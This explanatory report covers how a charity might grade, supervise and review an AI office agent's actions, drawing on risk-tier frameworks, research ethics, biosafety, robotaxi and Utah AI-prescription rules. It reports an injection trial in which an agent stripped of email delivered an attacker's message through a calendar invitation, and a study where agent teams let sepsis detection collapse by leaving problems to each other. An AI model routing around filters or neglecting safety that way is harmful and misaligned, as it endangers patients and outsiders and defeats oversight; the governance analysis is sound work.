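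Ethics review can usually pay less attention to repetition because a study has a limited number of participants. With 40 nurses and one procedure each, the same risk per procedure would produce 0.004 expected harms. The US list for expedited review also limits repetition directly in some cases, for example by capping how much blood researchers may draw in eight weeks. An AI agent has no such natural limit. The bioethicist Nir Eyal said at the workshop that someone is more likely to be harmed as the number of third parties grows.

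A permission should therefore include a yearly limit on expected harm. If the charity would accept one harm in ten years, the risk per action would have to be no more than 1 in 500,000. A trial could hardly prove that. By a statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 actions without a failure, which would take the office agent 150 working days. For 1 in 500,000, it would need 1.5 million actions, or 30 years.

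Reducing the number of actions that can hurt anyone is much easier. If only ten of the 200 daily actions affect outsiders, the expected number of harms falls from five a year to one every four years, even if the agent does not improve. The committee should also set separate limits for minor and serious harms, since five duplicate receipts are a nuisance but five leaked addresses could be dangerous.

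Five harms a year is not automatically a reason to refuse, because staff make mistakes too. If staff would cause ten by sending the same messages, the agent is an improvement. The committee should make this comparison whenever the agent takes over existing work. The comparison is less useful when the agent does something staff would never have had time to do, such as writing to hundreds of strangers on Christmas Day.

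Many organisations may also use the same agent. If 1,000 charities each caused five harms a year, the total would be 5,000, but each charity's committee would see only its own five. A shared committee, perhaps run by an association of charities, could combine their records. Together, the charities would complete 1.5 million actions in eight working days, enough to measure a risk of 1 in 500,000 if they noticed and reported the harms. The shared committee could also review a whole class of use once, such as answering routine questions, so that each charity would only have to check that its own use belonged to the approved class. Rid and colleagues proposed a similar division of work between national and local committees for research procedures.

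The Zurich case also shows how class approval can go wrong. The researchers had cited a provision for "group applications", which allowed them to apply before they had fully defined each study, and the moderators objected to this provision. Approval for a class of AI agent uses should specify the tools, the recipients, the identities the agent may claim and the maximum number of messages a year. A charity that wants to go beyond these limits should have to apply again.

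## Combining containment, supervision and review in one permission scheme

For each action an AI agent can take, a permission scheme has to specify what barriers surround it, who supervises it, and what review it needs before it starts. The charity first has to decide what to grade. It can then set all three according to how much harm a mistake could do and to whom.

### Agent, tool or call

Grading the whole office agent would put a file search under the same restrictions as a payment. Grading each tool is better but still too coarse, because one tool can perform both low-risk and high-risk actions.

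In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) grades single calls to calendar, email and file tools by how reversible they are and how far their effects spread. Searching a calendar is R0, the mildest of four tiers. Adding a private event is R1, moving a meeting and notifying everyone invited is R2, and deleting a recurring event is R3. For email, writing a draft is R1, sending it to an outsider is R2, and deleting messages in bulk is R3. The tier depends on both the tool and the call's arguments, which are the details the model fills in, so a tool that reads one record can move to a higher tier when it is called with arguments that export every record.

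Such a scheme works only if something checks a tool call's arguments before the call runs. Ordinary software can check a recipient, an amount or a folder, but not the wording of a message. The most practical thing for the charity to grade as one action is a tool together with limits that software can check, such as "pay a supplier on the approved list up to $500".

### Schemes that grade by consequence

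The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* grades each AI agent as a whole. Assessors score twelve factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high), including reversibility, autonomy, memory, data sensitivity, and the routes by which data can leave. A score of 3 on any factor puts the agent in the top tier.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve classes of action. They run from A1 (reading) through A3 (drafting for a person), A5 (changing internal records), A7 (contacting outsiders) and A9 (moving funds) to A12 (creating other AI agents or giving them credentials). Each deployed agent has a list of permitted classes and a list of prohibited ones. The office agent would need A1, A3, A5, A7 and A9. The classes don't depend on an action's size, so a $5 payment and a $5 million payment are both A9. Any cap on payments appears separately,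 among the agent's controls.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades what an AI agent has already done, from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). This is a good way to test a barrier. In one trial, a filter removed dangerous tools, including email, from an agent under attack, and the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero by the usual pass-or-fail measure. But in one run the agent delivered the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The pass-or-fail check covered only emails, while the run was L4 on the severity scale, an effect on another party. The charity should identify every tool that can carry text to an outsider, including the payment tool, because a bank transfer usually has a reference field.

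The order of the levels is debatable. Permanently deleting the user's own files is L3, and any effect on an outsider is at least L4. If the office agent destroyed the only copy of the donor records, that would rank below mistakenly sending an outsider a calendar invitation, even though losing the records would probably do more harm.

| Scheme | What it grades | Grades | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
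| ARC | A whole AI agent | 3 tiers, from 12 factors | The developers scored seven invented profiles |
| Hsu and colleagues | The actions open to a deployed agent | 12 classes | None yet; the paper is a working draft |
| Owiredu-Ashley | The worst thing an agent did in one run | 7 levels | A program graded 410 runs, and three AI models graded 188 of them |
| Younesi | A single call with its arguments | 4 tiers | Small trials, with no clear benefit from the tiers |

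Younesi's trials tested how a small AI model decided when to hand a step to a stronger one, using the risk tier as one of several signals. When handovers were equally frequent with and without the tiers, the model completed 82.7% of 52 tasks in both cases. Risky mistakes fell from 5.8% of steps without the tiers to 3.8% with them, a difference of one step. The tasks contained no R3 actions, so the trials could not show whether the top tier is useful.

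### How far raters agree

A grade is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. Of the four schemes, only Owiredu-Ashley's has been tested for agreement between raters, and the raters were three AI models. They reached 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, and each matched the program's grade in 86% to 97% of runs. However, all three graded every escalating chain as L4, because their grades reflected the worst single action and not the escalation. AI models may therefore grade single actions fairly well but sequences poorly.

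Agreement was much lower on a vaguer question. For *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, a person and an AI model each rated the sensitivity of the data in 60 office tasks, and they agreed on only 60% of the tasks. Most of the disagreement came from the middle grade. When the model chose "medium", the person's answers were spread almost evenly over low, medium and high. The researchers dropped the sensitivity ratings from their measurements.

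*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tools into five classes of reversibility. Shaad Sufi, a coauthor, rated 148 tools and gave 75 of them (51%) the same class as the draft, 67 a higher class and six a lower one. An AI model proposed most of Sufi's ratings, so the 51% does not measure agreement between two independent people. The reasons for the differences are more useful than the percentage. The draft ratings and Sufi's were based on different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the result, who had to be able to undo it, and whether to count a failure that might not happen.

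Hsu and colleagues plan to test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Nobody can say which of these schemes is most consistent until somebody runs such a test with people.

### Three questions for each action

The charity can avoid some of these disagreements by resolving Sufi's uncertainties in advance. Assessors assume the action goes wrong. They count only what somebody could actually restore, and they treat anything an outsider has seen as impossible to take back.

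| Question | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility: who can restore the earlier state? | Charity staff, within a working day | Only somebody outside, such as a supplier | Nobody |
| Reach: how many people or records can one action affect? | One | Two to ten | More than ten |
| Outsiders: whom could a mistake harm? | Nobody outside the charity | People who wrote first or agreed to deal with the agent, and only slightly | Strangers, or anyone who could lose safety, privacy, reputation or help they depend on |

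These grades are an illustration and nobody has tested them. The third question is mainly about third parties, but it also covers suppliers who have agreed to deal with the agent, which avoids disputes about who has agreed to what.

Assessors should grade an action before they take any supervision into account. Otherwise a bookkeeper's approval would lower a payment's grade, and somebody could then cite the low grade as a reason to drop the approval.

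Two members of staff should answer separately. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes a process in which three raters each place a tool on a five-level scale, and a person reviews any case where the ratings are two or more levels apart. The charity could use the higher grade if its two answers are one level apart, and have a third person decide if they are two apart.

### A weighted score

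Many organisations would want to combine the grades into one number. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of the worst error, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total number of points for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A read-only tool adds 0.5 or 1 point, a tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and a tool that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the most serious. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

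The cap on tools sensibly limits how much the number of tools can raise an agent's score. One agent in the paper's simulation has 60 read-only tools and almost no power to do harm. Plain addition would give it 32 points, but the formula gives it 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3.

But the cap also applies to dangerous tools. An agent with the highest impact (10), the lowest autonomy (1) and the maximum tool score (20) scores 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is below the cutoff for Tier 2. So an agent that could do the worst possible damage, with at least four tools for irreversible actions, would be in the mildest tier as long as somebody approved each action.

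This agent arguably cannot exist, because the paper's example of impact 10 is an agent that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation, whereas autonomy 1 means that a person confirms everything. But the same problem arises at autonomy 2, where an action goes ahead after a time limit unless somebody intervenes. An agent with impact 10, autonomy 2 and a single tool for wire transfers scores 0.6 × 10 × 2 + 0.4 × 5, which is 14 again. The tier determines how much testing an agent gets. Tier 1 agents must pass tests with planted instructions, but Tier 3 agents need only a check on the general pattern of their outputs, so the wire-transfer agent would miss the test it most needs.

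The formula also treats approvals as highly reliable. Moving from autonomy 5 to autonomy 1 reduces the first term by 80%, even though people in Yan's study who had to approve every action let through 40% of those that went too far.

An agent's tier can also depend on a single point in its impact score. The office agent has two tools for reading, one for editing files, one for email and one for payments, so its tool score is 13.5. If routine actions go unreviewed, its autonomy score is 4. With an impact score of 4, its total is 15.0, which puts it in Tier 3. With an impact score of 5, its total is 17.4, which puts it in Tier 2. Two sensible people could easily differ by that one point when judging how much harm the agent could do.

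### Letting the worst factor decide

ARC avoids this averaging by putting a system in the top tier if any single factor is high, because its developers argue that no number of low-risk properties should make up for one high-risk property. For example, an AI system they profile that advises on decisions averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it may read regulated data. The wire-transfer agent would also be in the top tier.

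The scheme places some agents in too high a tier. Of the seven profiles the developers scored, four are in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the bottom. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in the middle tier, because it remembers the current session and can see confidential code. An agent must score 1 on every factor to be in the bottom tier, and few useful agents will.

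Adding factors makes over-grading worse. Suppose each of the twelve factors has an independent 10% chance of scoring 3. Then 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of agents would be in the top tier. Real factors tend to rise together, which would lower the figure, but adding a factor can still only raise an agent's tier, never lower it. If most agents are in the top tier, nobody can use it to decide which agents to look at first.

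The office agent would be in ARC's top tier because it sends email, which can't be taken back. Removing its email and payment tools might not lower its tier, since it would still read donor records. The controls for this tier include outside validation and possibly board approval. A charity would probably ignore a scheme that required its board's permission to search its own files.

ARC's developers acknowledge that some people may find the rule too restrictive, but argue that early warnings help companies build safeguards in time and that strict governance will encourage better products in the long run. They also accept that scoring is subjective. In one of their own examples, an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 for its authority to act, although the scoring guide gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. Under the worst-factor rule, that one score determines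 whether the agent is in the middle or top tier.

The rule works better if the charity applies it to each action separately, with three questions instead of twelve, because a high grade for email then has no effect on file searches.

### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore has published some of the most detailed government guidance on AI agents, but the guidance does not set tiers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists factors that affect the severity of a failure, such as access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions, and factors that affect its likelihood, such as autonomy and task complexity. Organisations decide how to combine these factors.

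A case study in the framework shows how Dayos, which sells automation software, did this for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, are in the lowest tier. The AI agent resolves these with the user, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which includes security changes.

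Three tiers are easy for staff to remember, but the boundaries between them seem less sound. Dayos puts requests for access in the lowest tier and changes to permissions in the highest, though granting access normally means changing a permission. It also treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, staff could change it again, but they could not undo the disclosure of anything the impostor had already read.

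The Monetary Authority of Singapore published a design for banks in July 2026 that checks each proposed action just before it runs. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, software compares the action with the bank's rules, then denies, escalates, automatically executes or observes it. Each bank still has to write these rules. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the design is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what supervisors will expect.

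Banks elsewhere have even less guidance. Hsu and colleagues point out that in April 2026 the US banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk. The European Union's AI Act grades the use of an AI system, so it does not specify which actions an agent may take.

### One tier or several grades

A single tier is easy to explain, write into a contract and count, but actions in the same tier can need opposite treatment. Three questions with three grades each allow 27 combinations, which a worst-factor rule reduces to three tiers.

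Two actions can share a worst grade of 3 but need different safeguards, so a duty attached to that tier would be wrong for one of them. Permanently deleting a file is irreversible but usually harms nobody outside the charity, so it needs a technical barrier but no ethics review. Passing a message about a neighbour in difficulty to the duty worker is easy to correct, because the message stays in the inbox, but a mistake could cost the neighbour their privacy or the help they need. A committee should review how the agent does this, but the agent should not wait for approval each time, because delay is itself harmful.

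The charity should therefore keep the three grades separate and let each one set its own duties:

- **Reversibility sets the barrier and the timing of supervision.** At grade 1, a log or version history is enough, and people can check afterwards. At grade 2, the charity caps the possible loss and checks the same day, while a supplier or bank may still be able to help. At grade 3, the action takes a separate path outside the agent and a person approves it first, unless the charity has fixed both the text and the choice of recipient in advance.
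- **Reach sets the volume.** Above ten people or records, the work goes out in batches, with a pause to look for complaints.
- **The grade for outsiders sets the review.** Grade 1 needs none, grade 2 needs one trained reviewer, and grade 3 goes to the committee.

Busy people will not read a full profile. Hsu and colleagues propose one with an autonomy tier, a domain, two lists of actions and a set of controls from a catalogue of 55. A bank's risk department might welcome this detail, but a charity's receptionist would not. The charity can keep the full grades for the people who set permissions and show everyone else one of three labels: "runs alone", "asks first" or "blocked". Staff can then see what to do without reading the reasons, which stay in the table.

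The table should also describe how supervision works in practice. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by its approval records. If people approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as working without step-by-step approval. If nobody at the charity ever changes or rejects the drafts for an "asks first" action, that action may in effect be running alone.

### Teams of AI agents

Grading each AI agent separately can miss what several agents do together. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they complete an action that none of them is allowed to take alone. ARC gives a team the highest tier of any member, which does not solve the problem, because a team of three low-tier agents still gets a low tier.

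Suppose the charity splits the office agent into an inbox reader and a payment agent, then adds an email writer that contacts outsiders. The inbox reader can see a donor's bank details but cannot send anything, and the email writer can send email but cannot open the donor files. If the inbox reader can pass free text to the email writer, together they can leak the details. The charity should grade agents that can exchange free text as one agent with all their permissions combined. It can grade them separately if they can exchange only a form with fixed fields.

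Faults also spread between agents in a team. Narayanan and Nagaraj record which agents use each other's output, and when an agent fails a test, they block every agent that depends on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. Blocking contains a known fault, but it does not reveal a dangerous combination of agents that each work correctly.

A second agent does not necessarily provide an independent check either. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that when many agents use the same underlying model, some risk remains however many agents there are, because one fault can affect them all. The numbers in their models are illustrative, but the basic point is hard to dispute. If the agent that makes payments accepts a false invoice, a checker built on the same model may well accept it too.

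Agents can also behave worse in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. Each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

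The teams mostly gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave.

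The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams less often tested the finished program on real data, less often noticed the missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the differences in behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. An AI model identified the behaviours from the records, and it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

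Some obvious remedies, including a group chat and peer review among the agents, did not work reliably. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level, though one model still fell eight points short on the news task. The study covered only Claude models.

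This remedy conflicts with the principle of least privilege, because the safety lead needs more access than the other agents. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager needs less access, but it did not reliably close the gap. A reasonable compromise is to let a lead agent change drafts and working copies, where people can undo its mistakes, and to keep the existing barriers on sending and paying. The charity should also make one person responsible for the team's combined result, since staff, like agents, can leave problems for each other to handle.

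### The office agent's permissions

The table lists the grades for reversibility, reach and outsiders, in that order. The charity has a single office agent here, so it also has to consider what the agent's tools can do together. Under these rules, the agent never sends text it has written to an outsider until a person has read it. Even a payment reference can contain only an invoice number.

The last row has no grades because its actions would change the agent's abilities and make every other row unreliable. The charity blocks some other actions only because none of the agent's tasks need them.

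| Action | Grades | Permission | Barriers | Supervision | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find information for a colleague | 1-1-1 | Runs alone | Read-only access, limited to files the colleague can open; a log | The colleague who asked | None |
| Edit an ordinary file | 1-1-1 | Runs alone | Named folders; version history | Colleagues who use the file; the office manager can restore it | None |
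| Write a draft reply | 1-1-1 | Runs alone | Access to the drafts folder but not to the mail password | The person who releases the draft | None |
| Pass on a message about someone in difficulty | 1-1-3 | Runs alone | One internal address; the original stays in the inbox | The duty worker, or a deputy, confirms the same day | Committee |
| Pay a known supplier up to $500 | 2-1-2 | Runs alone | The bank enforces approved accounts, the $500 limit and a daily cap; software allows only an invoice number as the reference | The bookkeeper reads the payment list every afternoon | One reviewer |
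| Send the fixed receipt | 3-1-2 | Runs alone | A separate mail program; fixed text; one receipt per sender per day | The office manager checks a weekly sample | One reviewer |
| Answer a routine question | 3-1-2 | Asks first | The mail program replies only to the sender, without attachments | A named colleague reads and releases each reply | One reviewer |
| Pay a new supplier, or a known supplier at a new account | 3-1-2 | Asks first | The agent only prepares the payment; the bank requires the bookkeeper's own login | The bookkeeper phones the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice | One reviewer |
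| Change the list of households that receive food parcels | 3-1-3 | Asks first | The agent edits a copy | The parcel coordinator accepts or rejects each change | Committee |
| Email an appeal to 500 businesses | 3-3-3 | Asks first | Approved text and addresses; batches of 50; a simple way to stop further emails | A manager reads the responses before releasing the next batch | Committee |
| Pay more than $500 | 2-1-2 | Blocked | The bank refuses the payment | The bookkeeper pays by hand | New application to change this |
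| Delete a file permanently | 3-1-1 | Blocked | The agent's account lacks the right | The office manager deletes files | New application to change this |
| Share a file with an outsider, or open a web page | 3-1-3 | Blocked | The drive and the network refuse | The office manager receives an alert | New application to change this |
| Install skills, change its own settings or create other AI agents | None | Blocked | Locked settings | The office manager receives an alert | New application to change this |

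If ten of the agent's 200 daily actions are in the "asks first" rows, staff could spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. Approving all 200 at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes.

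## Raising or lowering an agent's tier and reporting incidents

The charity's table records what people decided before the office agent started work. They will want to loosen some restrictions as they gain confidence and will have to tighten others after a mistake or a software update. In all three older fields, people can usually add a restriction quickly but need someone else's approval to remove one.

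### Who can relax a restriction

Under the current NIH Guidelines, US laboratories need NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. NIH's draft policy would keep this rule for a first request involving a pathogen in risk group 3 or 4. NIH would publish each approval, and local institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) could then approve later requests for research that NIH had already allowed at lower containment. For risk group 2, the full IBC would decide without NIH. *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a February presentation by NIH, had also included the option of NIH deciding every request for groups 3 and 4.

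In a first request to lower containment, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has to explain to NIH why the work is less dangerous than the pathogen's risk group suggests. It sends a description of the pathogen and the planned experiments, its own risk assessment, and supporting data, such as measurements showing that a modified strain is weaker. Years without an accident would not replace that evidence. An IBC can require higher containment without asking NIH. Its approvals last at most three years, after which the team has to apply again, and the team needs approval before making any change that could affect the safety assessment.

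Researchers who study people also need approval before they change an approved study, although one experienced IRB member can approve a minor change. They may make a change without approval only to remove an immediate hazard to participants. The full board reviews its riskier studies again at least once a year, until little more than data analysis remains. Since the 2018 revision of the rules, studies that qualify for expedited review have generally not needed this yearly review. That exemption would suit an AI agent badly, even if it may be fine for a fixed set of interviews, because the agent's supplier may replace the model several times a year.

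California grants permission for automated cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver on board, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo received the first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and won approval to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023.

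Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won the same approval on the same day and lost its driverless permits within eleven weeks. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Because permits came in stages, the department did not have to ban Cruise completely. It suspended both driverless permits but let the company keep testing with a driver.

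### Utah's AI prescriptions

An AI pilot programme in Utah uses similar stages. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that the state has authorised the company Nolla Health to let AI issue first prescriptions for acne. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

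| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

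To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla runs for twelve months. Nolla cannot use its exemption for services outside its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment, so it could not start treating eczema, for example, just by updating its software. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs, which gives it a financial reason not to rush through the stages.

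Utah already had a pilot in which software from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, it covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That rate would miss Nolla's 95% target. The sample was small and the figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

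Utah's medical board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. State officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) because a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision. That is reasonable if the physicians review carefully, but less so if they approve renewals as readily as programmers approve permission prompts. A high rate of agreement between the physicians and the software could result from either good software or inattentive reviewers.

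Utah can also withdraw permission. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a company that fails to meet its obligations may have to submit fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the company loses its protection from the licensing authority. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

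### What a clean record proves

If an AI agent makes errors at a rate *p*, the probability that reviewers find no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, so a higher error rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

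After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. The true rate could be far lower, but the record does not show this. The same formula gives the 30,000 clean cases needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If Nolla's physicians review 10% of prescriptions in the third stage, the company would have to issue about 300,000 prescriptions for them to review 30,000.

Even after a perfect first stage, the error rate could still be 3%, which would mean 15 errors among the next 500 patients. Nolla's target of 95% agreement allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and with five, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%.

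A first stage without serious adverse events would show even less about the software, because two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so four weeks is also too short to judge many of the results. The second stage is a better test because the prescriptions reach patients without prior approval. A bound of 0.6% could be acceptable for a mild cream that a patient can stop using, but not for a drug that could kill someone at the wrong dose.

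Sampling in the third stage will miss most rare mistakes. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including an error. A physician must also review every reported side effect, which helps but cannot catch a mistake that nobody notices, such as a prescription for a patient whose spots have another cause.

A company can also get an agent through a test by repeating it until the agent passes. An agent with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 cases without an error. If the company starts a new count after every failure, the agent has a 39% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. A permission scheme should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep the failed ones in the record. With one error in *n* cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 4.7/*n*,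 so an agent that fails once needs about 790 cases for a bound of 0.6%.

The cases also have to be independent and typical of future work. If the office agent sends 500 copies of the same receipt, the charity learns little except that the template works. Similarly, 30,000 genuine invoices would not show how the agent would handle a convincing fake.

### When the record no longer applies

The rule of three applies only if the same system keeps doing the same kind of work. A new model can behave very differently from the old one, even if both come from the same developer. Changing the prompt to request faster replies may make the agent skip a check. If the charity adds a tool for opening web pages, thousands of well-handled emails provide no evidence of how the agent will handle text from those pages.

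The work can also change while the software stays the same. A fundraising campaign might triple the number of messages, or a local flood might fill the inbox with urgent requests of a kind the agent has never seen.

Strictly speaking, each of these changes resets *n* to zero for the affected actions. At eight routine replies a day, the charity would take about three months to reach 500 cases, so an agent with quarterly model updates would never finish its trial.

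An easier method is to replay old work. The charity could keep 300 past messages, with personal details removed and the correct response recorded, and run the new version on them in a disposable workspace. If it makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 1% for messages of that kind. Staff should add some hostile messages and then supervise a shorter live trial, because a replay covers only situations that somebody thought to save.

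When the model changes, some actions need more retesting than others. The bank's $500 limit works equally well with a new model, but the agent could become better or worse at recognising a message from somebody in difficulty. The charity should spend most of its testing time on actions that rely on the agent's judgement.

A clean record also doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would do. Nolla can move from approval beforehand to review afterwards partly because a physician who finds a bad prescription can tell the patient to stop, but the charity can't recall an email. If the agent wrote 500 routine replies without an error, the charity would still have to allow for a 0.6% error rate, or 12 bad replies a year out of 2,000. It would do better to have a separate program send fixed texts for the most common answers, such as opening hours, and keep human approval for the rest.

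### Incident reports in the three fields

The table compares the main federal duties in the United States. The laboratory column describes the NIH draft, which is not yet in force.

| | Laboratory | Carmaker | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Infections; escapes that could affect the community; any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4; exposures at BSL-2 that need specific treatment; work without approval | Crashes with a driving system at Level 2 or above in use within the previous 30 seconds, if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk; serious or continuing breaches of the rules |
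| To whom | NIH | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The IRB, the institution's officials and the federal government |
| How fast | Within 24 hours, with a full report within 30 days | Within five days; monthly for many lesser crashes at Levels 3 to 5 | "Promptly"; federal guidance suggests telling the IRB about serious harm within a week |
| What the public sees | The report, on the institution's website | Crash data, with some details withheld | Usually nothing |

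A carmaker's duty to report an incident depends mainly on the outcome. If an automated car runs a red light and misses everyone, its maker does not have to file a crash report. Under the NIH draft, a laboratory at BSL-3 or BSL-4 would have to report an equipment failure that could have released a pathogen, even if the backup system worked. The draft's rule is a better model for AI agents, because a failed barrier is a warning whether or not anyone gets hurt.

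On NIH's draft reporting form, a laboratory gives a timeline, the training of the people involved, any departure from procedures, the root cause and the corrective actions. It must also say when it will complete any unfinished correction. The report identifies staff by job title, so other laboratories can learn from the incident without being told who was to blame.

Under the draft, a new national centre would collect voluntary reports of near misses in confidence and remove identifying details. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless a pathogen had escaped into the environment or infected someone. People are more likely to admit a mistake if they are unlikely to lose their job for it. Aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from pilots and others.

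Protection should not cover concealment. Cruise omitted from its written crash reports to the federal regulator that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A regulator cannot decide whether to withdraw a permit if the company leaves out the most important part of the incident.

### Duties for AI agents in late 2026

Organisations that run ordinary AI agents have no comparable general duty to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would not require a report if an office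 agent sent an email to the wrong person.

The European Union's AI Act includes rules for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but the main duties for those systems do not apply yet. Most AI office assistants would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

Older laws can still apply. If the office agent leaked donors' bank details, the charity might have to notify the donors under its state's data-breach law. European data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. Neither duty would cover a false invoice that the bank refused to pay, although a report of that near miss could warn other charities that use the same agent.

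Public lists of AI incidents accept many more kinds of case, but reporting to them is voluntary. Utah made reporting a condition of permission for its pilots. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. It must also pass on complaints and any harm to health it learns of. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* says the state expects quarterly public updates that give the pilot's current phase and the dates of phase changes. An organisation that buys an AI agent could write similar duties into its contract, including advance notice of model updates.

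### Rules the charity can adopt now

The rules below are an illustration, and nobody has tested the thresholds.

| Event | Immediate effect | What restores the permission |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or mail program refuses three of the agent's actions in one day | The agent can no longer send or pay anything without approval | The office manager reads the log and records the cause |
| The agent harms an outsider or exposes private data | The action is blocked, and the person responsible hears within 24 hours | The original reviewer or committee accepts a written cause and correction |
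| The model, prompt, tools or access to data change | Actions that rely on the agent's judgement return to a person | The new version passes the replay and 100 supervised cases without a serious error |
| The kind or number of messages changes sharply | The reviewer grades the affected actions again | The reviewer approves the new use |
| A supervisor leaves without a deputy | The actions they supervise stop | The charity names a replacement |
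| A year passes | The permission expires | The manager applies again |

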